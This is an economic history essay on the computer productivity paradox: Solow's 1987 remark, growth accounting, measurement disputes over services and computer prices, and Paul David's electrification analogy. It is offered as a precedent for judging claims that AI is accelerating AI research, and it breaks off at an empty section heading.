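# The computer productivity paradox as a precedent for the dispute over AI-accelerated research

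## What economists measure, and what Robert Solow noticed in 1987

The computer productivity paradox is the observation that computers spread through the economy from the 1970s on while measured productivity growth stayed low. American economists argued over it for more than a decade. Some doubted that computers did much for the economy as a whole. Others thought the gains were real but the official figures missed them, or that firms needed more time to learn how to use the machines. The argument died down after productivity growth accelerated in the second half of the 1990s, and it came back when growth slowed again.

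The episode bears on how long people disagree about a new technology's effect on growth when the technology is already visible everywhere. The same question has now come up over AI research. Companies that build AI systems use them to write code and run experiments for the next ones, and researchers dispute whether AI is improving faster as a result. The debate over computers is well documented, so a reader can trace who believed what, which figures they relied on, and when they changed their minds. Following it requires a handful of measures and one formula.

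### Output per hour, prices and capital

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a workshop makes 1,000 chairs in 500 hours one year and 1,050 chairs in 500 hours the next, its labour productivity rises 5%, from 2.0 to 2.1 chairs an hour. The calculation is the same for a whole country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official US figures quarterly in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), divides an index of real output by an index of the hours of everyone who worked, including proprietors and unpaid family members. Most economists quote the figure for the nonfarm business sector, which made up about 76% of GDP in 2025 and excludes farms, government, non-profit institutions and households. When changes are small, productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours. In the second quarter of 2026, as first published, output grew at an annual rate of 1.7%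 and hours at 0.3%, so labour productivity grew at 1.4%.

Getting from money to quantities is harder, because dollar sales can rise when firms sell more or when they charge more. Statisticians separate the two by dividing sales by a price index called a deflator. If an industry's sales rise from $100 million to $110 million while its prices rise 4%, its real output is 110 divided by 1.04, or about $105.8 million in the first year's prices, which is growth of 5.8%. But if the goods also got better, and a proper allowance for quality would have put the price rise at only 1%, real output actually grew by 8.9% and the official figure is about three points too low. If hours did not change, official labour productivity growth is too low by the same amount.

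Workers also produce more per hour when they have more equipment to work with. Capital deepening is growth in the amount of capital per hour worked. If a firm had $40 of equipment for every hour worked and now has $42, its capital has deepened by 5%, and its output per hour will normally rise even if its machines and workers are no better than before.

Economists take that effect out by using total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If hours and capital both grow by 2% and output grows by 3%, TFP has grown by 1%. American statisticians long published it as multifactor productivity. The handbook chapter in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity Measures* defines it as value-added output per combined unit of the two inputs, where value added is what a business produces beyond the materials it buys in. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1983)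 presented new annual indexes of it going back to 1948, so economists had official figures on both measures by the time the argument about computers started.

### The growth-accounting formula

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into the part that comes from each input and a remainder:

output growth = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of hours) + TFP growth

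Economists use the income shares to estimate how much output would rise if one input rose a little and the other stayed the same, which nobody can observe directly. They reason that a firm in a competitive market keeps hiring until the last hour of work adds about as much to revenue as it costs in wages, and keeps buying machines on the same principle. If so, an input's earnings are a fair guide to how much it adds to output.

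In a made-up economy, wages come to 70% of income and owners of capital get 30%. In one year output grows 4%, capital 5% and hours worked 1%. Capital contributes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points and labour 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. Together they account for 2.2 of the 4 points, and the remaining 1.8 is TFP growth.

In the same year, output per hour worked grew by 3% (4 minus 1) and capital per hour by 4% (5 minus 1). Capital deepening contributed 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points, and TFP contributed 1.8, as before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1991) did this calculation for American manufacturing from 1948 to 1990 and split labour productivity growth of 2.8% a year into 2.0 points from multifactor productivity and 0.8 from capital deepening.

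Much of the later dispute over computers is about how to interpret the terms of this formula. Economists calculate TFP growth by subtraction rather than measuring it directly, so errors in the other terms end up in it. If a bad deflator had cut recorded output growth in the example from 4% to 3%, recorded TFP growth would have fallen by more than half, from 1.8% to 0.8%. TFP growth also reflects much besides technology, such as better management or busier factories. It includes the schooling and experience of the workforce too, unless the statistician has adjusted for them separately.

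Economists weight each kind of capital by its share of income, so capital that earns a small share adds little to measured growth even when firms are buying it very fast. The result of a 1994 calculation for computers depended on this. If machines add more to output than their owners earn from them, the weight is too small, and the excess ends up in TFP, where economists can't separate it from everything else TFP includes.

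Still, the method can show differences that don't appear in a plain growth rate. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour productivity in American private business grew by 1.3% a year from 1973 to 1979, 1.2% from 1979 to 1990 and 1.3% from 1990 to 1997. Although these rates are nearly identical, TFP and capital deepening account for virtually all of the growth in the 1970s but not in the later years.

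### A remark in a book review

The sentence that became the paradox's slogan appeared in the *New York Times Book Review* on 12 July 1987. Its context matters because people usually quote it alone. Many credit it to the *New York Review of Books*, but Yoram, who blogs as the Stand-Up Economist, looked for the printed page and found that that magazine had no issue of that date.

*We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987) reviewed *Manufacturing Matters*, a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, who directed a research group on the international economy at Berkeley. Another economist's review, also titled *Manufacturing Matters* (Bhagwati, 1989), described the two as political scientists trying to startle a complacent nation into defending its industries. Solow, a professor at MIT, was unusually well qualified to interpret productivity figures, having introduced growth accounting thirty years earlier.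 In December 1987 he gave his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*.

He agreed with much of the book. The United States could not pay for its imports of manufactured goods by selling services abroad, he wrote, because the sums were far too large. Trade would eventually balance regardless, if only through a cheaper dollar and lower real wages. Balancing it while paying high wages was the hard part, and it required American industry to match its rivals in productivity, quality and design.

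Solow was annoyed by Cohen and Zysman's explanation of how industry had fallen behind. He found it vague and full of truisms presented as hypotheses, and he doubted that they knew any better than he did what had let Japan and West Germany get ahead. Cohen and Zysman believed that American firms had failed to exploit a revolution in manufacturing, which they called Programmable Automation. Yet they wrote that they didn't need to show any break in past productivity growth, since a break would depend on how well firms used the new machines. Solow called this a "cop-out". He replied that they, like everyone else, were somewhat embarrassed that what everybody felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan. He then wrote his famous line, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

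In context, Solow's remark is narrower than the slogan. He objected to people who announced a revolution and then excused themselves from looking for it in the figures. He allowed that the revolution "may even be so". He did not claim that computers were useless, estimate what they contributed, or explain why the gains were missing.

The excuse is not silly. Firms that use a machine badly will get little out of it, and economists later made a serious historical case for long delays. But Cohen and Zysman did not say when the gains should appear or how large they should be, so no productivity figure could have counted against them.

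### The slowdown after 1973

Solow could take the slowdown for granted because by 1987 everybody in the field knew about it. To put numbers on it one has to pick a data vintage, meaning the figures as published at a given date, since statisticians go on revising them for years. The vintage here is that of July 2009, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in nonfarm business productivity, 1947-2008* (2009), and Solow's own numbers will have differed in the decimals. On those figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the following averages for labour productivity growth in nonfarm business. The last column is arithmetic on them:

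| Period | Growth per year | Time for output per hour to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 1973–1979 | 1.2% | 58 years |
| 1979–1990 | 1.4% | 50 years |
| 1990–1995 | 1.5% | 47 years |

A difference of 1.5 percentage points a year becomes large as it compounds. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate from 1973 to the summer of 1987, when Solow's review appeared, an hour of American work would have produced about a fifth more than it did.

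The slowdown also began too early for the boom in office computing to have caused it. Growth dropped after 1973, and the weakest period in the table ended two years before IBM sold its first personal computer. Firms had owned mainframes for much longer, but the boom came in the 1980s, when growth was if anything slightly better than in the late 1970s. Economists have proposed oil shocks, heavier regulation and a decline in the quality of labour, among other causes. Whatever the cause, the puzzle about computers is why growth did not recover once firms had bought so many of them.

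Even that is hard to pin down, because nobody can observe the 1980s without computers. If other forces had pushed growth down to 1.0% and computers had added back 0.4 points, the official figure would be 1.4%, as in the table, and Solow could have written the same sentence. The table helps us detect whether growth changed, but attributing the change to a cause requires something like the formula above, with all its assumptions.

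### One quarter, one year and the trend

Detection is also slow, for reasons that have little to do with technology. Economists care about trend growth, the underlying rate after setting aside quarterly noise and the business cycle. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the whole business sector show that labour productivity changed at annual rates of −1.0%, 4.5%, 5.2% and 1.6% in the four quarters of 2025, and grew by 2.5% over the year to the fourth quarter. Someone looking at a single quarter could have seen either a decline or a boom.

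Some of the noise arises because the published rate is what a quarter's change would come to if it continued for a full year. In the third quarter of 2025 the index rose from 117.7 to 119.2, or about 1.3%, which compounds to 5.2%. An error of a quarter of a percent in that quarter's hours or output would therefore shift the published rate by about one percentage point. Firms also add to the noise because they tend to keep trained staff when sales fall, so output drops faster than hours and productivity falls. When sales recover, the same staff produce more.

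Productivity figures are also revised after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported growth of 4.9% for nonfarm business in that same quarter, against 1.9% over the year. In January 2026, ColoradoBiz reported that economists credited investment in AI with lifting output. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warned that quarterly figures swing widely, though it also noted generally firm increases since late 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) later raised the quarter's figure to 5.2% because it had lowered its count of hours, while output was unchanged. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 was also revised, from 1.4% to 2.1% by November, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

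A full year of data is only somewhat better than a quarter. Suppose, for illustration, that trend growth rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, and that actual growth in a typical year differs from the trend by 1.5 points in either direction. A single year at 2.5% would be ordinary under the old trend. Averaging several years helps, but the likely error shrinks only with the square root of the number of years, to 0.75 points after four years and 0.5 after nine. It therefore takes about nine years for a one-point rise to be twice the likely error, and longer in practice, because the old trend isn't known exactly.

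Solow's observation met this standard. Productivity had been growing at about half its old rate for fourteen years, and hardly anyone disputed that recorded growth had slowed. But averaging doesn't remove an error that goes the same way every year, such as a price deflator that keeps missing improvements in quality.

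## 1987 to 1999: was the growth there but uncounted?

Economists in the 1980s had a particular reason to suspect this kind of error, because the firms that bought most of the computers sell things that are hard to count. Zvi Griliches of Harvard made this argument in his 1994 presidential address to the American Economic Association. As Triplett (1998) reports in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, Griliches pointed out that more than 70% of private investment in computers had gone into wholesale and retail trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services. He thought the gains there were "likely to be quite real" but "largely invisible in the data".

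In *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power* (1988), Martin Baily of the Brookings Institution and Robert Gordon of Northwestern University asked how much of the slowdown in productivity growth came from measurement errors. On the figures they had, labour productivity in nonfarm business grew by 2.45% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 0.84% a year from 1973 to 1987, a drop of 1.6 percentage points.

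### What a bank, an insurer and a supermarket produce

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, used about 800 price indexes in the 1980s to turn sales into quantities. It had no price index for about 8.5% of private business output and worked from wages or costs instead. In banking, its statisticians assumed that real output moved in step with employment. A bank that handled twice as many payments with the same staff was recorded as having the same output, so its measured labour productivity could hardly grow. Recorded labour productivity growth in banking was 0.00% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 0.05% a year from 1973 to 1987. According to surveys by the Bank Administration Institute, a worker processed 265 cheques an hour in 1971 and 825 in 1986, a rise of 7.6% a year.

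The Bureau of Labor Statistics had a better index for banks, built from counts of cheques, loans and trust accounts, but left it out of its national productivity figures. The index grew by 2.25% a year from 1967 to 1973, 0.45% from 1973 to 1979 and 1.76% from 1979 to 1985. Baily and Gordon suspected these rates were also too low. The index weighted each activity by the labour it used, so when a bank replaced labour-intensive personal loans with automatic credit lines, the new lending got a low weight because it took little work.

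The treatment of insurance was stranger. An insurer's output in dollars is the premiums it collects minus the claims it pays, and the statisticians deflated that margin with the price of whatever the policy covered: car repairs for car insurance, medical costs for health insurance. Baily and Gordon's example is a health policy that costs $100 and pays for nine visits to a doctor at $10 each, which leaves the insurer $10. Some years later the same policy costs $465, a visit costs $50, and the insurer keeps $15. Because medical prices have risen fivefold, the statisticians would divide the $15 by five and get $3, a 70% fall in the insurer's recorded output even though its service is the same. Dividing by 1.5, to reflect the 50% rise in the insurer's own charge, would correctly give $10.

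Baily and Gordon thought the price index for medical care neglected tremendous improvements in quality. Manuel Trajtenberg later estimated quality-adjusted prices for CAT scanners and found that they had fallen about as steeply as computer prices. The official figures could not have shown this decline, since, as Triplett remarks, they did not even record how much scanning equipment hospitals bought.

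In retailing, productivity figures based on sales leave out some of what customers gain. Supermarkets' sales per hour of work, adjusted for food prices, fell by 13% between 1972 and 1985. Over the same years the average store went from 9,000 different items to about 17,500, and many stores added delicatessen counters and longer opening hours. A shop that stays open late spreads much the same sales over more hours of work, so its measured productivity falls while its customers are better off. To estimate the value of longer hours, Baily and Gordon used an admittedly extreme case, the German rule that closed nearly all shops at 6.30 on weekdays and early on Saturday afternoon. If such a rule forced every American over 15 to do five hours of shopping a week in time worth $8 an hour to them instead of $3, the loss would be $25 a week each, or $239 billion a year, about 5% of national output in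 1987.

William Nordhaus of Yale, who commented on the paper, was less impressed by variety. He found that breakfast cereals took up about 5% of the shelves at his local grocery, and asked readers how much worse off they would be with half as many cereals. He also pointed to services that had got worse or disappeared. Doctors no longer made house calls, and drivers buying petrol got their hands dirty and no longer had their windscreens cleaned or received a free map.

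### A price for computing power

Before the mid-1980s, the Bureau of Economic Analysis in effect assumed in its accounts that computer prices moved like those of other machinery. It then adopted a quality-adjusted index, a change that Triplett dates to 1985 and Baily and Gordon to early 1986. To build this kind of index, known as a hedonic price index, statisticians collect the prices, speed and memory of many models and use a regression to estimate how much more buyers pay for each extra unit of speed or memory. They then use the estimates to put a money value on the improvement in a new model. In Baily and Gordon's illustration, a new computer costs 10% less than the old one and its extra speed and memory are worth 40%, so the index falls by 50%, whereas comparing price tags alone would show a 10% fall. A mainframe that IBM introduced in 1984 cost half a million dollars, the same as one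 from 1960, and had 1,452 times the calculating power.

With the new index, the deflator for office and computing machinery fell by 14% a year from 1969 to 1987, and firms' real purchases of it grew by 24% a year from 1979 to 1987. Labour productivity in the industry that made the machinery rose by nearly 12% a year. Nordhaus calculated that this one industry accounted for two-thirds of the recovery in manufacturing productivity after 1979. The accounts now showed large gains from making computers and hardly any from using them, which made Solow's puzzle worse. Baily and Gordon asked where the "black hole" was that the machines were disappearing into.

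Some economists thought the fall in computer prices was an illusion. Edward Denison, a pioneer of growth accounting, called it unprecedented and objected that a hedonic index measures what buyers will pay for quality when it should measure what quality costs to produce. Triplett replied that French statisticians had since found similar falls, that semiconductor prices had dropped even faster, and that car prices had fallen comparably early in the twentieth century. Other sceptics said that people use only a fraction of a new computer's capacity to type the same letters. Triplett answered that the buyer has paid for the capacity, and that leaving a machine idle makes sense when it is very cheap. He concluded that the indexes did not seriously overstate the fall in prices, and if anything understated it, because they ignored improvements in the software that came with the machine.

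The weights caused a separate error. The accounts valued each year's goods at 1982 prices. With computer prices falling 14% a year, a machine that cost $1,000 in 1987 would have cost about $2,100 in 1982, so every dollar firms spent on computers in 1987 counted roughly double. Baily and Gordon estimated that this overstated the growth of real national output by 0.8 points in the year to mid-1988. The national accounts were therefore overstating growth in one place and understating it in others, and the existence of errors alone did not show whether the total was too high or too low.

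### Which errors can explain a slowdown

Baily and Gordon's most useful contribution was to point out that a measurement error can explain the slowdown only if it affects the national total and was larger after 1973 than before. Economists applied the same test when growth slowed again after 2004.

Suppose true growth falls from 3.5% to 2.0% a year and statisticians miss one point of it every year. They record a fall from 2.5% to 1.0%, so the measured slowdown is 1.5 points, the same as the true one. If they instead miss half a point before growth falls and a full point afterward, they record a fall from 3.0% to 1.0%. The measured slowdown is then 2.0 points, half a point more than the true one.

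Gordon himself had found a real case of uncounted growth. He had collected more than 25,000 prices of durable goods from sources such as Sears catalogues and used-tractor guides, and concluded that the official deflator for business equipment had risen about three percentage points a year too fast between 1947 and 1983. Correcting this very large error raised the growth of private output by 0.23 points a year before 1973 and by 0.26 points after, which accounts for 0.03 points of the slowdown.

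Measurement error can also grow because industries whose output is intrinsically hard to measure make up a steadily rising share of the economy, which Gordon later identified as Griliches's main point. On Baily and Gordon's figures, trade, finance, insurance, real estate and services made up 42.8% of business output in 1973 and 49.0% in 1987. If statisticians missed two percentage points of growth a year in those industries throughout the period, the shift would raise the national error from 0.86 to 0.98 points and explain 0.12 points of the slowdown. For the shift alone to explain the whole 1.6-point slowdown, they would have to miss about 26 points a year. The shares are in constant prices and so inherit some of the measurement errors, but even if the true shift were twice as large, statisticians would have to miss about 13 points a year, which is still implausibly large.

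When statisticians miss an improvement in a service that one firm sells to another, they can credit the gain to the wrong firm and still get total output right. For example, a haulier carries furniture for a factory, which sells it to households. In the first year the haulage is worth $100 and the furniture sells for $1,000, so the factory contributes $900. In the second year, at unchanged prices, the haulage is worth $110 and the furniture $1,050, so the factory contributes $940. Statisticians who miss the haulier's improvement record $100 for the haulier and $950 for the factory, but the total is still $1,050. If households had bought the haulage themselves, the national figures would have missed the $10.

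Most business services, like the haulier's, are inputs to other firms' production. Software was also counted as an input until 1999, when the accounts began to treat firms' purchases of it as investment. Errors in measuring inputs cancel only if the statisticians measure the buyer's output correctly. When a bank buys better software and the accounts estimate the bank's output from its headcount, they miss the gain at both stages. The mismeasurement argument therefore depends mainly on what households buy.

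### Baily and Gordon's estimates by industry

The industry figures gave the test plenty to work on. The last column summarises the two economists' judgement of each.

| Industry | Growth in output per hour, 1948–73 | Growth, 1973–87 | Baily and Gordon's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 4.0% | −1.8% | Fairly well measured, so the fall is real |
| Electricity, gas and sanitary services | 5.9% | 0.8% | Fairly well measured, so the fall is real |
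| Manufacturing | 2.9% | 2.6% | Recovery in the 1980s probably overstated a little |
| Construction | 0.6% | −1.8% | Decline probably spurious, but similar errors before 1973 |
| Transportation | 2.3% | 0.2% | Much of the slowdown fictitious |
| Retail trade | 2.4% | 1.1% | Supermarkets' slowdown mostly real |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 1.4% | −0.5% | Growth understated, probably more after 1973 |

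Mining and utilities are the strongest evidence against the mismeasurement argument. They had the largest slowdowns, and statisticians have no special difficulty counting tons of coal or kilowatt-hours. Baily and Gordon also removed services, finance, construction and transportation from the business sector, and growth in output per hour in the remaining industries still slowed by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the whole sector.

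The same exercise supports the argument better for the years when firms were buying computers in bulk. From 1979 to 1987 the remaining industries grew by 2.5% a year and the whole business sector by 1.3%. Part of that gap comes from the computer makers, since the remaining industries grew by only 2.0% without them. And if the excluded industries suffered only from bad measurement, some of their missing output would already be in their customers' figures. Still, something held down the hard-to-measure industries more in the 1980s than before, and a measurement error that grew as computers spread would have that effect.

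One error in the transportation figures arose because the official price index for air travel ignored discount fares. The index nearly tripled between 1972 and 1986, while the airlines' revenue per passenger-mile rose by about 60%. On the official figures, output per airline employee fell slightly over the period, but measured in passenger-miles it rose by 3.9% a year.

For finance, insurance and real estate, the two economists could only guess how much official figures understated growth. They put it at about 1.1 percentage points a year before 1973 and 2.3 points after. Adding those amounts to the recorded rates gives 2.5% and 1.8%, which reduces the industry's slowdown from about two points to less than one.

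Little of this shows up in the national total. Consumers' spending on business services and air travel came to 4.1% of national output in 1982. Even if the understatement in those services had worsened by three points a year after 1973, it would explain only 0.12 points of the slowdown, which Baily and Gordon thought further study might raise to 0.2. They attributed another 0.3 points to a decline in the quality of labour, an error in measuring the workforce that is unrelated to uncounted computer services. Together these explained about 0.5 points of a 1.5-point slowdown. Nordhaus called the labour part fragile, since two of the three studies behind it found almost no decline. Without it, errors in measuring output explain 0.2 points, about half of which is conjecture.

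### What the mismeasurement argument could still explain

In 1996 a commission of economists under Michael Boskin, which the US Senate had set up to examine the consumer price index, produced a larger estimate of error. It concluded that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Consumer services accounted for about 0.4 of those points, and Triplett thought most of that 0.4 would carry over into the productivity figures as missing output.

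However, the estimate covered recent years. If the index had been just as wrong in the 1960s, its error could not explain the slowdown, and Triplett found little evidence that the error had grown. He also argued that measurement would have worsened gradually, as services grew and products multiplied, whereas productivity growth fell abruptly after 1973.

Growth can also appear to speed up when it hasn't, if statisticians correct a price index from one year onward and leave earlier years unchanged. Gordon (1999), in *Has the "New Economy" Rendered the Productivity Slowdown Obsolete?*, counted improved price deflators among three causes of the late-1990s rebound in productivity growth.

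Computers may still have produced gains that nobody counted. That question is separate from the slowdown, which Griliches in 1997 called a problem "but not a computer problem". Household services other than housing, plus net exports of services, made up 43% of private non-housing purchases in 1996. If computers had improved all of these services by an uncounted 1% a year, growth would have been understated by about 0.4 percentage points a year. That estimate is generous, since the total includes bus rides and haircuts. Triplett guessed that mismeasurement of services worked in the right direction to resolve the paradox but was too small to do so.

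Evidence from manufacturing also counts against the argument. Jeremy Leonard, an economist writing in World Economic Affairs (1999), noted that most studies of firms in the 1970s and early 1980s found a negligible or even negative link between computer investment and TFP. The link was weak in most of manufacturing, where the output data are fairly reliable, so bad measurement in services cannot explain why factories gained so little from computers.

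### The rival explanations

In 1988, Baily and Gordon listed four other possible reasons for the missing payoff. Firms might need years to retrain their staff, or might use computers mostly to take business from one another. Managers might waste computing power on paperwork, and offices might have become more pleasant places to work. Erik Brynjolfsson's 1993 survey grouped the possible explanations under mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement. Triplett assessed seven positions, including those about computer prices and hard-to-measure services.

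One explanation is that computers were not really everywhere. They made up about 2% or less of the capital stock, so they carried little weight in growth accounting. Triplett accepted this as a reason output had not grown faster, but pointed out that it did not explain slow growth in total factor productivity, which he believed was what Solow had in mind. Others hoped for a delayed payoff like the one from electric motors, but Triplett rejected the comparison because the price of computing had fallen much further and faster. Baily and Gordon had also doubted that a payoff was coming, since productivity growth in services was still getting worse.

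Triplett agreed that some benefits go uncounted because no statistic covers them. Icons and menus that make work more fun, for example, don't raise measured output unless they also help people do more work. He also described a toy company that designs and markets its products from a US head office and has them made in Asian factories. Computers make this arrangement possible and the owners richer, but the national accounts have no measure of what a head office produces. He did not estimate the size of these uncounted benefits, and he suspected that technologists had exaggerated how much more fun computers made work.

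One possible explanation for the paradox is that computers mainly shift profits between firms. Suppose two mail-order companies share a market of $100 million. One spends $2 million on computers to find its rival's best customers and gains $5 million in sales. The rival buys the same system and wins those sales back. Each purchase made sense for the buyer and would look productive in a study of that firm alone. Together the firms have spent $4 million, but the market is still $100 million.

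Triplett distinguished private from social gains without estimating the size of the difference, and the evidence came from one industry. Timothy Bresnahan, Paul Milgrom and Jonathan Paul concluded in 1992 that better information in the stock market changes who receives the gains without adding to them. Baily and Gordon had used the securities industry as a case study. Shares traded per worker there grew by 12.7% a year from 1979 to 1987, which they took as a sign of uncounted productivity growth. If most of that trading moved money from one investor to another, much of it was not a gain to the country.

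He was equally undecided about whether computers are less useful than people think. There were many anecdotes. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1998 that companies abandoned 42% of their information-technology projects before completion, and the Internal Revenue Service had lost more than $3 billion on one. Leonard cites harder evidence. In experiments in the early 1980s, composing a document on a word processor cost about as much as writing it out for a typist, because highly paid professionals spent more time on it and revised it more, without improving it much. Professional typists, however, became far more efficient when they switched to word processors. Catherine Morrison's study of 20 manufacturing industries found that the extra cost of computers exceeded the extra benefit from 1982 to 1987, and up to 1991 in durable goods.

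Triplett saw that such evidence supports opposite forecasts. Firms may have used good machines badly, in which case they will gain a lot once they learn to use them well, or they may have bought too many machines that were never as good as they believed. He thought research on the question had not got much further than the comic strip *Dilbert*.

The last position starts from the large number of new products. Many business economists believed that productivity must be rising because they saw more innovation around them than ever. Triplett replied that they should have looked at the rate at which new products were introduced, not the number. If an economy has 100 products and 10 of them are new, it needs 11 new ones the next year to keep the same rate, and 26 a decade later. The average supermarket stocked 19,000 items in 1994, up from 9,000 in 1972, but the number had grown faster over the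 previous quarter of a century, when it more than quadrupled from 2,200. Triplett agreed that more new products appeared each year than in the past, but he did not think anybody knew whether the rate had increased.

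## 1990: electric motors and the case for a long lag

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, thought Solow's puzzle had happened before, with electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared its readers, about twenty years after Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor, with an observer in 1900. That observer lived about twenty years after Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan introduced the light bulb in 1879 and Edison's first generating stations opened in 1881. In 1899 electric motors made up less than 5% of the power capacity that drove machinery in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half, and factory productivity did not take off until then.

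David treated the dynamo, or electric generator, and the computer as examples of what economists now call a general-purpose technology, one that is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. He argued that such a technology yields little while firms fit it into arrangements designed for its predecessor. In his account, the large gains come after firms have changed their buildings, equipment and routines, which can take decades.

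### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1982), in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, used journals of the time to reconstruct how factories changed. A nineteenth-century factory usually had a central waterwheel or steam engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Many factories had several storeys to limit the length of the shafts. Managers had to put machines where a shaft could drive them, even if another place suited the work better.

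The first electric motors changed almost none of this. A large motor replaced the steam engine and turned the same shafts. Engineers then split the machines into groups, each with its own shorter shaft and smaller motor (group drive). Finally, they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts (unit drive). Devine found that electricity saved a little energy and sometimes made machinery cheaper to run, but that the main gain came from reorganising the factory.

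With unit drive, a machine could stand anywhere a wire could reach. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that walls no longer had to support heavy overhead shafting, so firms could put up lighter, single-story buildings. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and no longer doubled back. They could also rearrange one department without shutting down the whole plant.

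Firms had good reasons to wait. Many old factories still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay, and electricity from regional utilities was fairly expensive until its real price fell substantially around 1914–17. In the meantime, firms often added motors and kept the old equipment, which increased their capital without increasing output much. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an unsigned online summary of his 1990 paper, David also blamed a shortage of know-how. Architects and engineers had to work out the new designs site by site, and when their staff changed jobs, competitors got the solutions for free.

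### The surge of the 1920s

The motor shares in this table come from David and from David and Wright, and the productivity figures for manufacturing from Devine.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
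| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Factory output per hour grew by 1.2% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Between 1919 and 1929 factories raised output by 64% with 5% fewer hours worked. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half. David and Wright put total factor productivity growth in manufacturing at under 1% a year for about three decades and at more than 5% a year in the 1920s. This growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause must have been something most factories shared.

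The spread of motors cannot explain the surge by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that an electrified factory needs 25% less labour and capital per unit of output than a steam-driven one. If electrified factories go from 5% to 50% of production over twenty years, average productivity grows by about 0.6% a year. If they then go from 50% to 80% in ten years, it grows by about 0.9% a year. That is a rise of about 0.3 percentage points in the growth rate, whereas the actual rise was more than four. Something besides the number of motors must have changed around 1920, and David proposed that it was the move from group drive to unit drive.

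He compared industries and found that those that installed more motors to run machines on the factory floor had larger increases in TFP growth. According to the summary of his paper, this accounted for about half of a five-point acceleration. The comparison can't settle what caused what, because industries with booming sales built new factories, and new factories in the 1920s had electric motors. The summary says the best electric plants did appear first in industries with fast-growing demand, such as tobacco and transport equipment.

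Nine years later David and Wright gave changes in the labour market nearly equal weight as a cause. More than a million immigrants a year had come from Europe in the decade before 1914. The war cut off that supply, and Congress then restricted immigration by law. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright thought that the extraordinary growth of the 1920s came from new factories and a changed labour market together, not from technology alone. This weakens the precedent, since computers would have needed a similarly favourable change in the labour market.

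Later research also casts doubt on the length of the lag. An early version of *Powering Up Productivity* used data on industries in American counties from 1890 to 1940 to compare those that had used a lot of energy before electrification with those that had used little, at different distances from early hydroelectric plants. It found that electricity brought "rapid and long-lasting" gains in labour productivity. If that is right, the national figures rose late partly because few factories had much to gain from electricity at first, though those that did benefited quickly. Evidence on individual factories has been scarce because the census manuscripts were destroyed, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which instead uses North Carolina's reports on its manufacturers from 1905 to 1926.

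### What David inferred about computers

David inferred that in 1990 it was too early to be disappointed. David (2000) supported this in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* with estimates of the share of business equipment's work done by computers. The share was 0.56% in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990, so by the late 1980s computers had spread through American business about as far as electrification had spread through its factories soon after 1900. He also argued algebraically that a cost-saving technology adds most to TFP growth only after it has passed the halfway mark in its diffusion. In the illustration above, if adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, this contribution peaks when electrified factories account for about 54% of production.

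By the same algebra, electrified factories at 10% of production already add about a third as much to growth as they do at the peak. Slow diffusion alone therefore cannot explain a computer boom with no visible effect. Early users must also have been getting little from their machines, as firms with group drive did.

David wrote in 2000 that it was reasonable to wait for a surge, but that more computers would not necessarily raise productivity growth in the end, or spread along the same curve as electricity. He thought the close numerical parallels between the two were probably coincidence. His 1990 paper already included similar warnings, according to the summary. Factory buildings wear out, which eventually forces a firm to redesign, but a firm's records and procedures do not, so an office might put off reorganising for longer than a factory did.

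He also named the enthusiasts' mistake "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of middle age. Enthusiasts see an invention's distant future clearly but the immediate obstacles poorly. When the gains then fail to arrive when expected, others dismiss the invention altogether.

### Steam in Britain

Steam power seems to have taken even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) estimates, using growth accounting, that steam added no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth until 1830. The estimated contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, 80 to 100 years after the patent, and by then it included railways and steamships.

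The evidence from steam therefore supports David on timing, but the eventual gain was modest. Four tenths of a point a year is far below what American factories gained in the 1920s. The United States had a similar experience earlier. David points out that from the 1830s through the 1880s, American industry mechanised fast, but TFP growth was small and most of the growth in labour productivity came from capital deepening.

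### Prices and starting dates

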